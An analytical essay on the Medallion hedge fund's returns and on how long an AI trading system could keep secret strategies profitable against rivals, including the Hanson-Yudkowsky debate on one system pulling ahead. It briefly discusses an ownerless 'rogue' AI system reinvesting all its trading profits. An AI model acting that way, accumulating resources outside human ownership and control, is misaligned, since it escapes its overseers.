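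The dollar profits are therefore a better measure of what the methods are worth. Fin24 puts them at about $55 billion over 28 years, roughly $10 billion more than the funds of Ray Dalio and George Soros had made with more money and more time. Zuckerman's book gives trading profits of more than $100 billion through 2018, but that figure covers two more years and probably counts profits before fees.

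The detailed public record ends in 2018, so how well the methods work today is much less certain. *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) gives a return of 39.9 percent a year after fees since 1988, but this is so close to the usual figure for 1988 to 2018 that it may not include any later years.

### What outsiders know about the method

Simons told Teitelbaum that Medallion traded "everything". Former employees, court papers and a few talks by Renaissance's managers provide a little more detail. The fund holds thousands of positions at once, betting on rising prices with some and falling prices with others. Zuckerman describes both rapid trades and positions that last a week or two, while one of Fin24's sources says holding periods range from seconds to seasons.

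Some of the early signals were simple. If a futures contract opened far above its previous close, the traders who later started Medallion bet that it would fall, and if it opened far below, they bought it. Another used the 15-minute gap between the times when options and futures on the same American share index stopped trading.

Peter Brown, then co-head of the firm, gave another example in 2013. The French market was more likely to rise when the sun was shining in Paris. This was true only slightly more than half the time, so it made little money. Brown said that if a strong signal made obvious sense, other traders would have used it up long ago. Renaissance therefore looked for large numbers of weak signals, using about 90 PhDs and 10,000 processors.

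The fund combines these signals in one system. According to Fin24, dozens of strategies run together in several million lines of code. When someone proposes a new signal, the researchers check whether the system already contains it in another form and then decide how much weight to give it. They usually keep signals that have stopped working, because some recover.

Renaissance also spent heavily on collecting and correcting data so that researchers could test ideas quickly. PWL Capital's *Renaissance Technologies Medallion Fund* (2020) explains that in the early years the firm entered prices from written records, which few other firms bothered to do.

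Robert Mercer, who ran the firm with Brown, allegedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75 percent of its trades. The figure is second-hand, but it illustrates how little accuracy a fund may need. Suppose every trade gains or loses 1 percent. With 50.75 percent accuracy, the average gain is 1.5 basis points per trade. After 100 independent trades of equal size, the fund would still have about a 40 percent chance of having lost money. After 100,000 trades, the chance would be about one in a million. Real trades are less independent, since positions based on the same signal tend to succeed or fail together, so the fund needs many different signals as well as many trades.

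Borrowing enlarges these small gains. Fin24 cites documents filed with the US Department of Labor that show the fund borrowed four to five times its capital. In 2014 a US Senate subcommittee investigated how the fund borrowed. Deutsche Bank and Barclays held the shares in their own accounts, Renaissance decided what to trade, and the fund held options on the accounts' profits. This arrangement let the fund borrow more than an ordinary brokerage account would allow. Renaissance also claimed the lower tax rate for long-term investments, although the accounts made tens of millions of trades a year. The subcommittee estimated the tax saving at more than $6 billion. This saving does not explain the 66 percent return, which is calculated before investors' taxes.

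Outsiders still don't know which signals the fund uses, how it weighs them, how quickly they fade or how much profit each one makes. Many have guessed, and one theory was that Renaissance used voice-recognition software to listen to the noise of the futures exchanges. Simons told Teitelbaum that the firm's researchers laugh at such ideas.

### One secret or many

The fund's history suggests that its success did not come from a single great discovery. By April 1989 Medallion had lost about 30 percent from its peak. James Ax, the mathematician who ran it, had allowed for losses of that size and wanted to keep trading. Simons insisted on stopping to find out what was wrong, and Ax left. A small group that included Elwyn Berlekamp, another mathematician, spent six months overhauling the system, and in 1990 the fund gained 56 percent after fees.

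The fund's main source of profit then moved from futures to shares. Until the early 1990s, nearly all of the money came from futures. The group that traded shares was losing money when Mercer and Brown, who had worked on speech recognition and translation at IBM, took it over. They needed four years to get its system working, but by 2016 the group made most of the fund's profits.

A stream of new signals better explains the fund's returns. Fin24 reports that the early anomalies began to disappear as more firms learned to trade this way. Robert Frey, a former managing director, told Teitelbaum that people at Renaissance always believed "somebody would get there before we did".

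Campbell Harvey, a finance professor who advised Cornell, gives more credit to old signals. He thinks good ideas that the firm developed years ago have lasted because the people who know them stay. Both explanations may be partly right, and nobody outside Renaissance knows how much of the money each kind of signal earns. A thief who copied the whole system could compete for a long time if old signals earn most of it, but would soon fall behind if new ones do.

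### Trading costs and borrowing

Low trading costs must matter if the gain per trade is so small. In the example above, the fund would break even if buying and selling cost 1.5 basis points in total. A single order for about 0.006 percent of a day's volume would cost that much under the square-root rule if the share's daily volatility were 2 percent, though very small orders may cost less than the rule predicts. A rival who copied the signals but paid ordinary costs could easily lose money on them.

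Mercer and Brown's group studied how the fund's own orders moved prices and checked that its trades matched those its system had specified. Harvey suspects that Medallion is exceptionally good at keeping trading costs low, but admits to having no direct knowledge. Low trading costs can slow a fund's losses, but the fund still needs a predictive signal to make a profit.

Borrowing explains much of the 66 percent annual return. If each dollar of capital supports $5 of positions, those positions need to earn only about 13 percent a year, plus the interest on the loans. But borrowing multiplies losses as much as gains, so it cannot explain why the fund lost money so rarely. In a statement to Whyte's magazine, Zuckerman called plentiful cheap borrowing an overlooked key to the returns and added that the fund can get it because its profits are consistent. The fund therefore needed a trading edge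 before it could borrow on those terms.

With that much borrowing, a $10 billion fund may have to trade positions worth $50 billion. Price impact depends on the size of the trades, so the fund's capacity is larger than its cap.

### Could it be luck?

Medallion's lack of losing years proves less than it seems to, because among thousands of hedge funds a few will have excellent records by chance, and journalists will write about those. A fund with an 80 percent chance of making money each year has about one chance in a thousand of doing so 31 years in a row. CFO mentions about 2,600 hedge funds that reported results for August 2007. If all of them had those odds and lasted 31 years, two or three would have perfect records.

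The monthly results are much stronger evidence. Dewey reports in *Adversarial attacks in statistical arbitrage* that Medallion had only three losing months from 2000 to 2010 and lost less than 1 percent in each. Even a very good fund, one that makes money in 80 percent of months, would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of three or fewer losing months in 132, if the months are independent. Picking the best of a few thousand funds cannot explain this record.

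Medallion is unlikely to have earned its returns by taking a risk that rarely goes wrong, because it did extremely well in the stock market crashes of 2000 and 2008. Such a risk can make a fund look safe for years, like an insurer that has not yet had an earthquake. According to PWL Capital, Cornell also found that the returns did not come from the known risks for which markets usually reward investors. The profits are unlikely to be invented, because the fund pays them out and has had almost no outside investors to deceive since 2005.

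Chance limits what other traders can learn from Medallion. The fund might have closed in 1989 if Simons and Ax had settled their dispute differently. Other clever groups may have guarded their methods just as carefully and failed, and nobody has counted them.

### Cornell's puzzle and the replies

Cornell found no convincing explanation for Medallion's returns, which he thought were so large that they stretched "to the limit" the idea that the fund was simply better at trading than any other. Kenneth French, a finance professor who had commented on Cornell's paper, settled for that explanation anyway, telling Whyte that "they're just better than the rest of us". Harvey credited low trading costs, employees who stay, and discipline about the fund's size.

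A hedge fund consultant objected, more usefully, that Cornell had compared Medallion with the wrong businesses. Medallion is more like Hudson River Trading, a firm whose algorithms made about 5 percent of all American share trades in 2014, than like an ordinary investment fund. Such a firm doesn't need much capital, so its percentage return depends heavily on how much its owners leave in it. A firm that makes $7 billion a year on $10 billion of capital has a return of 70 percent. If it could make the same trades with $5 billion by borrowing more, its return would be about 140 percent, although its methods would be no better.

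This helps explain the percentages, but not how the firm makes $7 billion. Neither Cornell nor the others Whyte interviewed could name another quantitative fund that had done as well for as long. Private trading firms might have comparable records, but they seldom publish them.

Cornell called Medallion the "ultimate counterexample" to market efficiency, and the CFA Institute review describes it as a gross violation of the idea that past prices cannot predict future ones. PWL Capital's Benjamin Felix defends the theory, arguing that efficiency is a model that real markets never match perfectly and that Medallion may be profiting from the little inefficiency that remains. Rekenthaler (2017), in *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other*, quotes the finance professor Javier Estrada's view that one counterexample does not disprove a theory in the social sciences.

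Medallion's returns conflict less with efficient-market theory than they seem to. Much of the fund's data was public, but the patterns in it were not, and a pattern kept secret can stay profitable without contradicting the weaker version of the theory that Fama came to prefer. Still, it is surprising that so many capable people studied the same markets for 30 years without finding enough of the patterns to eliminate the profit.

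In *The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend*, Calvello (2020) blames Cornell's puzzlement on a belief that human reason must be able to explain investment results. Calvello points to AI systems that learn without human expertise and dismisses the claim that markets are too noisy for them. Medallion only partly supports this argument. Its system could make trades that no human would have understood, but scientists spent years choosing the data, testing the signals and building it.

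### The same firm's other funds

Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors, which have done far worse than Medallion. The largest, Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, opened in August 2005. It holds American shares for months or longer, whereas Medallion replaces its holdings dozens of times a year. Simons thought the fund could in theory manage $100 billion. Institutional Investor's *James Simons* reports that it returned a total of only 4.55 percent over roughly its first five years, while the S&P 500 share index fell by 5.34 percent.

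In 2018 the equities fund gained 8.5 percent and another outside fund, Institutional Diversified Alpha, gained 3.2 percent, compared with 76 percent for Medallion. Medallion's figure is probably before fees and the others after, which would overstate the difference. Medallion's fees, 5 percent of assets and then 44 percent of the remaining profit, would reduce its gain to about 40 percent. The gap was much smaller in 2016, when, according to Rekenthaler, Medallion gained 25 percent after fees, the equities fund 21.5 percent and Diversified Alpha 10.7 percent.

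So Renaissance's talent and research culture were not enough to produce Medallion's returns in its other funds. The difference probably comes from Medallion's short-lived trades, which can absorb only a limited amount of money. The comparison with the equities fund is imperfect, because that fund was meant to roughly track the market over time and add some profit from predictions. Renaissance may also have kept its best signals for Medallion, which its own staff own.

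As with Peter Lynch's Magellan fund, beating the market by a modest percentage can still produce a large profit when the fund is large. If the equities fund had beaten the market by 5 percentage points on the $25.6 billion it held in September 2007, it would have earned about $1.3 billion more a year.

### Two researchers who left

In 2003 two Renaissance researchers, Alexander Belopolsky and Pavel Volfbeyn, announced they were leaving for Millennium, which Jane Street sued two decades later. Fin24 reports that Millennium had offered them healthy bonuses and a large share of the profits they made. In Teitelbaum's account, Renaissance fired them for refusing to sign noncompete agreements. Renaissance sued both researchers and Millennium. The researchers denied taking any secrets, and all sides eventually settled.

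As in Jane Street's case, the lawsuit gave rivals some clues. A court decision in July 2007, much of it blacked out, described three strategies that Renaissance had explored. One used swaps (contracts to exchange payments), another used a system that matches buyers and sellers anonymously, and the third used lists of unfilled orders. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, suggested how the third might work. A fund that saw a large order to sell a stock at $15 while it was trading at $15.05 could bet that the price would fall.

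The departures and the clues do not seem to have done Medallion lasting damage. It averaged more than 40 percent a year after fees from about that time until 2016, and nobody has identified a rival fund that matched it. The two researchers may have taken nothing with them, or their knowledge may have been of little use without Renaissance's data, software and colleagues. Millennium may also have made good money from similar strategies without telling anyone. The public evidence does not show which of these is true, but it does show that an advantage with many parts can survive the loss of two people who knew some of them.

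Renaissance shares its secrets more freely among its employees than one might expect. Teitelbaum reports that the firm encourages new recruits to read the computer files on its past strategies, including the failures. Simons wanted everyone to know what everyone else was doing. This helps researchers improve one another's work, but any of them could reveal a lot.

The firm relies on its employees staying. They sign binding secrecy agreements, and a quarter of their pay goes into Medallion for four years. Almost nobody else may invest in the fund, so employees who leave for a competitor usually give up the best investment they are ever likely to have.

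Staff would have to be extremely reliable to prevent every leak. If 90 researchers each know something valuable and are equally and independently likely to leak it, each one's chance of doing so must be below about 0.12 percent a year to keep the firm's annual risk under 10 percent. Even at 10 percent, the chance of at least one leak in 25 years is 93 percent. Some of Medallion's ideas have therefore probably leaked, but the fund kept making money.

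### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many funds that traded shares with computer models lost money at the same time. Khandani and Lo, in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, argue that at least one large fund sold its positions quickly, probably to raise cash or reduce its borrowing. Its trades moved prices against funds with similar positions, which then lost money and had to sell too. Using simulated strategies and trading data, Khandani and Lo traced the start to two bursts of selling, on the morning of August 1 and on August 6. The strategies recovered strongly on August 10. Khandani and Lo call their explanation speculative because they could not see any fund's positions.

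One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week, and Renaissance's equities fund was down 8.7 percent for the month by August 9. Insiders told Fin24 that Medallion lost almost $1 billion, around a fifth of its value, within days. It recovered to finish August up 3.9 percent and the year up 85.9 percent.

The losses suggest that Medallion's positions overlapped with those of ordinary funds, but not necessarily that its methods did. A forum post by makloda (2007), *RenTec's Quant Equity Fund down 8.7% for August*, reproduces letters Simons sent to investors that week. Simons wrote that other funds "undoubtedly" shared some of the firm's signals, but he was writing about the equities fund, and said of Medallion only that it had "experienced some losses".

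Teitelbaum notes that Renaissance and AQR, another quantitative firm, had four of their ten largest holdings in common that June. This is weak evidence of copying, since the four were companies such as IBM and Chevron, which many funds own. Most of Renaissance's shares in them may also have belonged to its equities fund, which was much larger than Medallion.

Dewey suggests how Medallion could have ended up with the same positions as its rivals while using quite different methods. Suppose a fund sells a share day after day to raise cash. The price falls below what Medallion's models estimate to be reasonable, so Medallion buys. If this happens with hundreds of shares, Medallion gradually acquires the seller's portfolio, and it loses money if the selling continues. Dewey offers no trading records to support this, but it would explain how a fund that had almost nothing in common with its rivals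 in normal times could lose money alongside them.

The size of the loss is not enough to determine the amount of overlap either. If Medallion had $5 of positions for every dollar of capital, a 4 percent loss on those positions would have wiped out a fifth of its capital. All of the positions could have lost 4 percent, or 40 percent of them could have lost 10 percent while the rest broke even.

Secrecy did not protect Medallion from other investors' forced sales. At that level of borrowing, a loss of 20 percent on the positions would have wiped the fund out, and lenders might have demanded their money before then. Fin24 reports that Renaissance's executives were about to start selling when the market recovered. Dewey, citing Zuckerman's book, writes that Simons did reduce the fund's risk and that the fund would have made more money if he had not. Forced sales by others could also ruin an AI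 trader that borrowed too much, even if its secret strategy was good and no rival ever discovered it.

### Human rivals and AI rivals

Medallion's rivals knew there was something to find, had strong reasons to look for it and employed capable scientists, yet they did not compete away its profits in three decades. An AI system's secret strategy could therefore last a long time too, especially if it combined many weak signals with low trading costs. The potential profit is large but limited. Renaissance still kept Medallion at about $10 billion after three decades, and a fund of that size makes $6.6 billion a year at a 66 percent return.

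Medallion's rivals were teams of people, and people with the right skills were scarce. A competitor had to recruit them, collect the data and write the software, and Renaissance itself needed four years to make its share trading work. An AI system's rivals could start thousands of searches at once. They may also be able to rent the model that found its strategy, whereas Renaissance's competitors could not hire copies of Mercer and Brown. Medallion never faced that kind of competition, so its 30-year record is a poor guide to how long an AI system's edge would last.

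Medallion also began with an advantage that a newcomer would find hard to repeat. Few firms had large, clean sets of past prices in the 1980s, so Renaissance could search data that most other firms lacked. A new AI trader that uses the standard commercial datasets has the same data as every rival that can afford to buy them.

In 2020 Harvey predicted that machine learning, larger datasets and cheap trading would eventually let others work out Renaissance's algorithms. Medallion's results since then would be a good test, but the firm does not publish them. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* reports that the firm's equities fund gained 12.3 percent in the first ten months of 2026 and Diversified Alpha gained 22.4 percent. These are good results in a year when AI trading was widespread, but ten months is a short time, and both funds trade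 differently from Medallion.

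## Whether one system can replace strategies as fast as they fade

Renaissance seems to have kept Medallion profitable by finding new signals as old ones faded, and an AI system could try to do the same. If the system finds k strategies a year and each works for T years, it has about kT of them working at once.

Suppose it finds 20 a year and each lasts 18 months. It then has 20 × 1.5 = 30 at work. If AI rivals cut the life of a strategy to three months, it has 20 × 0.25 = 5. To get back to 30 it must find 120 a year, six times as many as before. (For strategies that fade gradually, T is the half-life divided by 0.69, so a half-life of 18 months counts as 26 months at full strength.)

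The loss of variety also makes profits less reliable. If each strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and their results are independent, a portfolio of 30 has a ratio of 2.7 and a portfolio of five has 1.1. The portfolio of 30 would do worse than safe bonds in about one year in 300, while the portfolio of five would do so in about one year in eight.

The system may also do better to stop looking for a kind of strategy that fades too quickly to repay the cost of finding it. Suppose each strategy costs $50,000 to find and earns $100,000 a year while it works. One that lasts 18 months earns $150,000, but one that lasts three months earns $25,000, half of what it cost to find.

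### Rivals also reach strategies first

The example overstates how well the system would do, because it holds k fixed. Faster rivals shorten the life of each strategy, and they also find some strategies that the system would otherwise have found first.

Suppose b new opportunities appear each year. The system finds any given one at a rate of h per year, and its rivals together find it at a rate of R. The system is first to a share h/(h + R) of them and then has each to itself for 1/R years on average, so the number it holds alone is

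bh / (R(h + R)).

If 40 new opportunities appear each year and both rates are two thirds, this gives 30 strategies, as in the opening example. The table shows what happens when the rivals become six times as fast.

| Speed of search | Found first, per year | Months alone with each | Held alone at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and rivals at the original speed | 20 | 18 | 30 |
| Only the rivals six times as fast | 5.7 | 3 | 1.4 |
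| Both six times as fast | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| Rivals six times as fast, system instant | 40 | 3 | 10 |

The last row matters most because the system needs 120 discoveries a year to get back to 30 exclusive strategies, but only 40 opportunities appear, so no amount of searching can make up the difference. These figures measure the loss of exclusive strategies, not of all profit. The system would still earn something after the first rival arrived, a bit less than half as much as before in Kyle's single-auction model.

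A newcomer can also look for old opportunities that nobody has found yet, but the easy ones run out. If there are 200 and the newcomer finds a tenth of those left each year, its yearly finds fall from 20 to 10 in under seven years. If rivals remove another tenth each year, the same fall takes a little over three years.

### Computing, data and capability

More computing lets a system test more ideas, but it does the same for everyone who can buy it. Dugast and Foucault (2025), in *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance*, model fund managers who test one possible predictor after another and stop when they find one that is precise enough. In a 2021 version of the paper, Dugast and Foucault showed that cheaper computing raises the precision managers require before they stop.

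A simpler search problem, without competition, shows the size of the effect. Suppose a predictor is equally likely to have any value from zero to $1 million, and each test costs $20,000. The best strategy is to stop at the first predictor worth at least $800,000, which takes five tests on average and yields about $900,000. If a test costs only $200, the threshold rises to $980,000 and the search takes 50 tests on average, but the average find is worth $990,000, only 10 percent more. When computing is a hundred times cheaper, every searcher gets close to the best available predictor, so none can do much better than the rest. A large computing budget would matter more if a few very rare predictors were worth enormous sums.

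More data makes the best predictors more precise, but Dugast and Foucault found that it can also lead managers to search less hard and can lower their average performance, because prices come to reflect more information. In the 2020 version of their paper, they also found that once data is abundant enough, managers' signals become more varied and their profits more unequal. With abundant data, a few managers may therefore earn large profits even if the average manager does worse.

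Private data can protect an edge even when everyone rents the same AI model. Jacobides, Winter and Kassberger (2010) argue in *The Dynamics of Wealth, Profit and Sustainable Advantage* that inputs anyone can buy become distinctive resources when a firm invests in adapting them. A trading system can adapt a rented model using records of how its own past orders moved prices. Its rivals will have such records only for their own orders.

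A lead in capability affects T more than k. If only the strongest model can find a strategy, the number of weaker rivals hardly matters until they get a better model. Suppose advances in AI make 40 such strategies discoverable each year and one system stays six months ahead of its rivals. It then has about 40 × 0.5 = 20 strategies to itself at any time, and it can maintain that number without increasing its lead.

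### When profits pay for more search

A system can spend its profits on searching, find more strategies and earn more. Whether this growth keeps accelerating depends on how fast the cost of each new discovery rises. Suppose that $1 million a year buys 20 discoveries, as in the example above, and that the number of discoveries grows with the square root of spending. The square root is an assumption, but some slowdown seems likely because the easiest discoveries come first.

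If each strategy earns $150,000 over its life, a system that spends $100,000 on searching finds about six, worth roughly $950,000. If it then spends all $950,000 on searching, it finds about 19 or 20, worth $2.9 million. This growth is very fast but soon stops. Profit is greatest when the system spends $2.25 million a year and finds 30 strategies worth $4.5 million. Beyond that point, an extra dollar of search brings in less than a dollar.

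When rivals cut the life of a strategy to three months, each strategy is worth one sixth as much. The most profitable search budget falls to $62,500 a year, which buys five discoveries. Yearly profit after search costs drops from $2.25 million to $62,500, one thirty-sixth of what it was.

Capacity also limits the feedback, since extra money adds nothing to a strategy that has reached its ceiling. This is one reason to doubt that an AI system with no human owner would gain much by paying no dividends. Xu and Shulman's rogue system could reinvest every dollar, but after the first few rounds it would have more money than it could invest well, unless it could also find strategies with higher ceilings.

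Rivals reinvest as well. If the system and its rivals all double their speed in the earlier example of 40 new opportunities a year, the system still finds half of them first, but it has each to itself for only nine months. It then holds 15 at a time instead of 30 and spends more on searching. It still can't safely opt out, because it would hold only 10 if the rivals sped up and it didn't.

### The argument for one system staying ahead

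The economist Robin Hanson and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over a broader version of this question on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They held a live debate at Jane Street in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability". In the summary that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes, "fast" means weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Local" means that one particular AI repeatedly improves itself and becomes far more intelligent than anything else around. Such a system could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

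Yudkowsky was writing about intelligence and technology in general. Applied to secret strategies, the argument needs four premises:

1. Valuable strategies exist that current systems will not find, however long they search.
2. A somewhat better system can find them.
3. That system can turn some of its gains into further improvement.
4. It improves faster than rivals can build, buy or steal something as good.

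Tests on software support the first two premises, at least for flaws. In the Windows test, GPT-6 Sol was still finding many new flaws in the last third of its search, when two of its rivals had nearly stopped finding any. The third premise is plausible, since profits can pay for computing and research, but the returns may diminish as they did in the square-root example.

The fourth is the hardest to defend. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that computing power has mattered far more than Yudkowsky's picture of AI suggested. If progress depends heavily on computing power, rich rivals can buy it too, and a poor system can't get much of it within hours. But a system needs a runaway lead only to leave its rivals behind for good. A steady lead of a few months would be enough to keep earning unusual profits, as the 20 strategies above show.

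### The argument for falling returns

Hanson thought the AI revolution would be gradual, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view that many people invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and that each invention gives others a starting point for the next. Hanson expects AI to help improve AI, but more slowly and in many places at once.

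The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate opens with an imaginary company, UberTool, that resembles a secretive AI trader. It keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to build better ones, until it is efficient enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had any chance. The next chapter considers a real candidate, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who wanted his team to improve its tools in the same way. His ideas were influential, but the team never came close to outpacing everyone else.

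The case against a lasting lead in trading is that the leading systems learn from similar data and use similar methods, so they search for the same strategies at the same time. On this view, anyone who expects to profit from searching can join in, and improvements spread before their inventor can use them to get far ahead. Returns therefore fall until they just cover the cost of searching, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

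How much a better system can earn depends on whether it finds the same strategies faster or finds strategies that others miss. Suppose a pool of strategies yields $100 million a year, each strategy goes to whoever finds it first, and an ordinary system costs $2 million a year to run. New systems join until each one just breaks even. A system that searches twice as fast at the same cost takes in $4 million, for a profit of $2 million, which is worthwhile but not enough to dominate. Now suppose the better system can also find strategies worth $20 million a year that the others miss. It keeps all $20 million a year until a competitor can find them too.

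The two sides disagree mainly about how much value only the best system can reach, and for how long. The premise that rival systems will find similar strategies is weaker than it looks, because AI models searching a large area without hints often found different flaws. The premise that improvements spread is stronger for methods that a company publishes or rents out than for a model it keeps to itself.

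### How long companies stay unusually profitable

Companies outside finance face much the same contest, and economists have followed their profits for decades. Mueller (1983), in *The Determinants of Persistent Profits*, studied 602 large American companies from 1950 to 1972. He divided them into six groups according to their profit rates in the first three years, and fitted a curve to each company's profits over the whole period:

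p = α + β/t.

Here p is the company's profit rate in year t minus the average, divided by the average. The temporary part, β/t, shrinks each year, and α is the level that remains. If competition removed all unusual profits, α would be about the same for every group.

In the most profitable group, α averaged 0.321 and β averaged 0.455. The curve puts these companies' profits 78 percent above average in the first year and 37 percent above it in the tenth, eventually leveling off at 32 percent above it. More than half of their advantage disappeared, most of it quickly, but competition did not remove the rest. In the least profitable group, α averaged −0.228, which means profits leveled off about 23 percent below average.

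Mueller could study only companies that survived. Of the 1,000 largest in 1950, just 583 were still independent in 1972. Other companies had bought 384 of the rest, and only 19 had gone into liquidation, so most of the missing companies did not simply fail. Mueller also admits that accounting differences may explain some of the differences in profit.

*Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US* (Gschwandtner, 2004) compared four periods, using a new sample of companies for each. The last column of the table shows the fraction of a temporary gain or loss that remained a year later. The two columns before it cover the most profitable third of companies, showing how far their profits started above the typical American company's and the level they were heading toward.

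| Period | Companies | Top third at the start | Top third in the long run | Temporary part left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–72 | 88 | 39% | 15% | 0.22 |
| 1960–80 | 137 | 73% | 42% | 0.18 |
| 1970–90 | 101 | 95% | 43% | 0.02 |
| 1980–99 | 92 | 106% | 70% | 0.04 |

Temporary gains disappeared much faster after 1970, but the lasting advantage of the best companies did not shrink. In an AI economy, individual strategies could likewise fade quickly while a few systems stay ahead. However, the top thirds contain only 30 to 46 companies each, and Gschwandtner suggests that volatile profits after 1980 may have lowered some figures in the last column.

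Wiggins and Ruefli, in *Schumpeter's ghost*, examined two large samples of firms over time and concluded that competitive advantage had become significantly harder to sustain. But Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer (2021) warn that researchers in this field have used such different methods that it is difficult to agree whether a new, faster kind of competition exists. Hirsch (2018), in *Successful in the Long Run*, reviewed 36 papers on persistent profits and found moderate persistence, along with signs that journals favour statistically significant results.

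The most direct challenge to Mueller comes from Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2020), in *Survival and the ergodicity of corporate profitability*. Their data cover 5,266 American companies, 498 of which lasted from 1980 to 2012. They could not reject the hypothesis that these survivors were equally profitable on average. Companies with shorter lives did differ from one another, and still did more than twenty years after they entered the data.

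This result doesn't rule out lasting advantages. The survivors typically earned about 9.5 percent of assets a year, and the spread around that rate corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If a single company's profits vary that much from year to year, its 33-year average has a standard error of at least 1.4 points. An advantage of a third, like that of Mueller's top group, would be about 3 points, so testing companies one at a time could easily miss it.

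Companies may also stay profitable for reasons that would not help a trading system. Mueller found in *Profits in the Long Run* that persistently profitable companies had high market shares and sold products that differed from their competitors'. Customers may keep buying a familiar brand for decades, but people selling shares don't accept a lower price out of loyalty to the buyer.

Wibbens's *Performance persistence in the presence of higher-order resources* offers a closer comparison. It separates resources that earn profits directly, such as brands and patents, from abilities that help a firm keep acquiring such resources, such as good forecasts and planning. These abilities are roughly like a high k. INSEAD's *Why some companies are more profitable for years longer than their competitors* (2018) reports that Wibbens based the model on 4,000 American firms over three decades. When the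 model included both kinds of resource, a competitive advantage lasted 18 years on average, compared with the five years people had previously assumed. The 18-year figure comes from the model rather than a direct count, but it supports the idea that a firm can outlast its individual advantages by being good at replacing them.

### New opportunities from a changing economy

The supply of strategies need not run out, because the economy keeps changing. Mueller notes that each period brings new uncertainties and new profits and losses, so profit rates are never all equal, even in a competitive economy. New companies, products and regulations give traders new things to judge, correctly or incorrectly.

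The same changes also end old strategies. Let opportunities expire at a rate of d per year, whether or not anyone has found them. The number the system holds alone becomes

bh / ((R + d)(h + R + d)).

At the original speeds, with 40 new opportunities a year and an expiry rate of one third, the system holds 16. If the economy changes twice as fast, so that b and d both double, it holds 20, only a quarter more. When everyone searches six times as fast, the same doubling raises the number from 4.4 to 7.9. Fast searchers find most opportunities before they expire, so they depend much more on the arrival of new ones.

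Change helps everyone who is searching for new strategies, though, and may even hurt the leader. In a new market, all traders have the same short price history, and years of records from an older market may be of little use. The leader does better if its methods or data carry over.

AI traders may create opportunities by making the same mistakes as one another, as they did when Ross and colleagues showed them misleading commentary. But a system could profit from a shared mistake only if it didn't make it, and one built from the same model as its rivals probably would.
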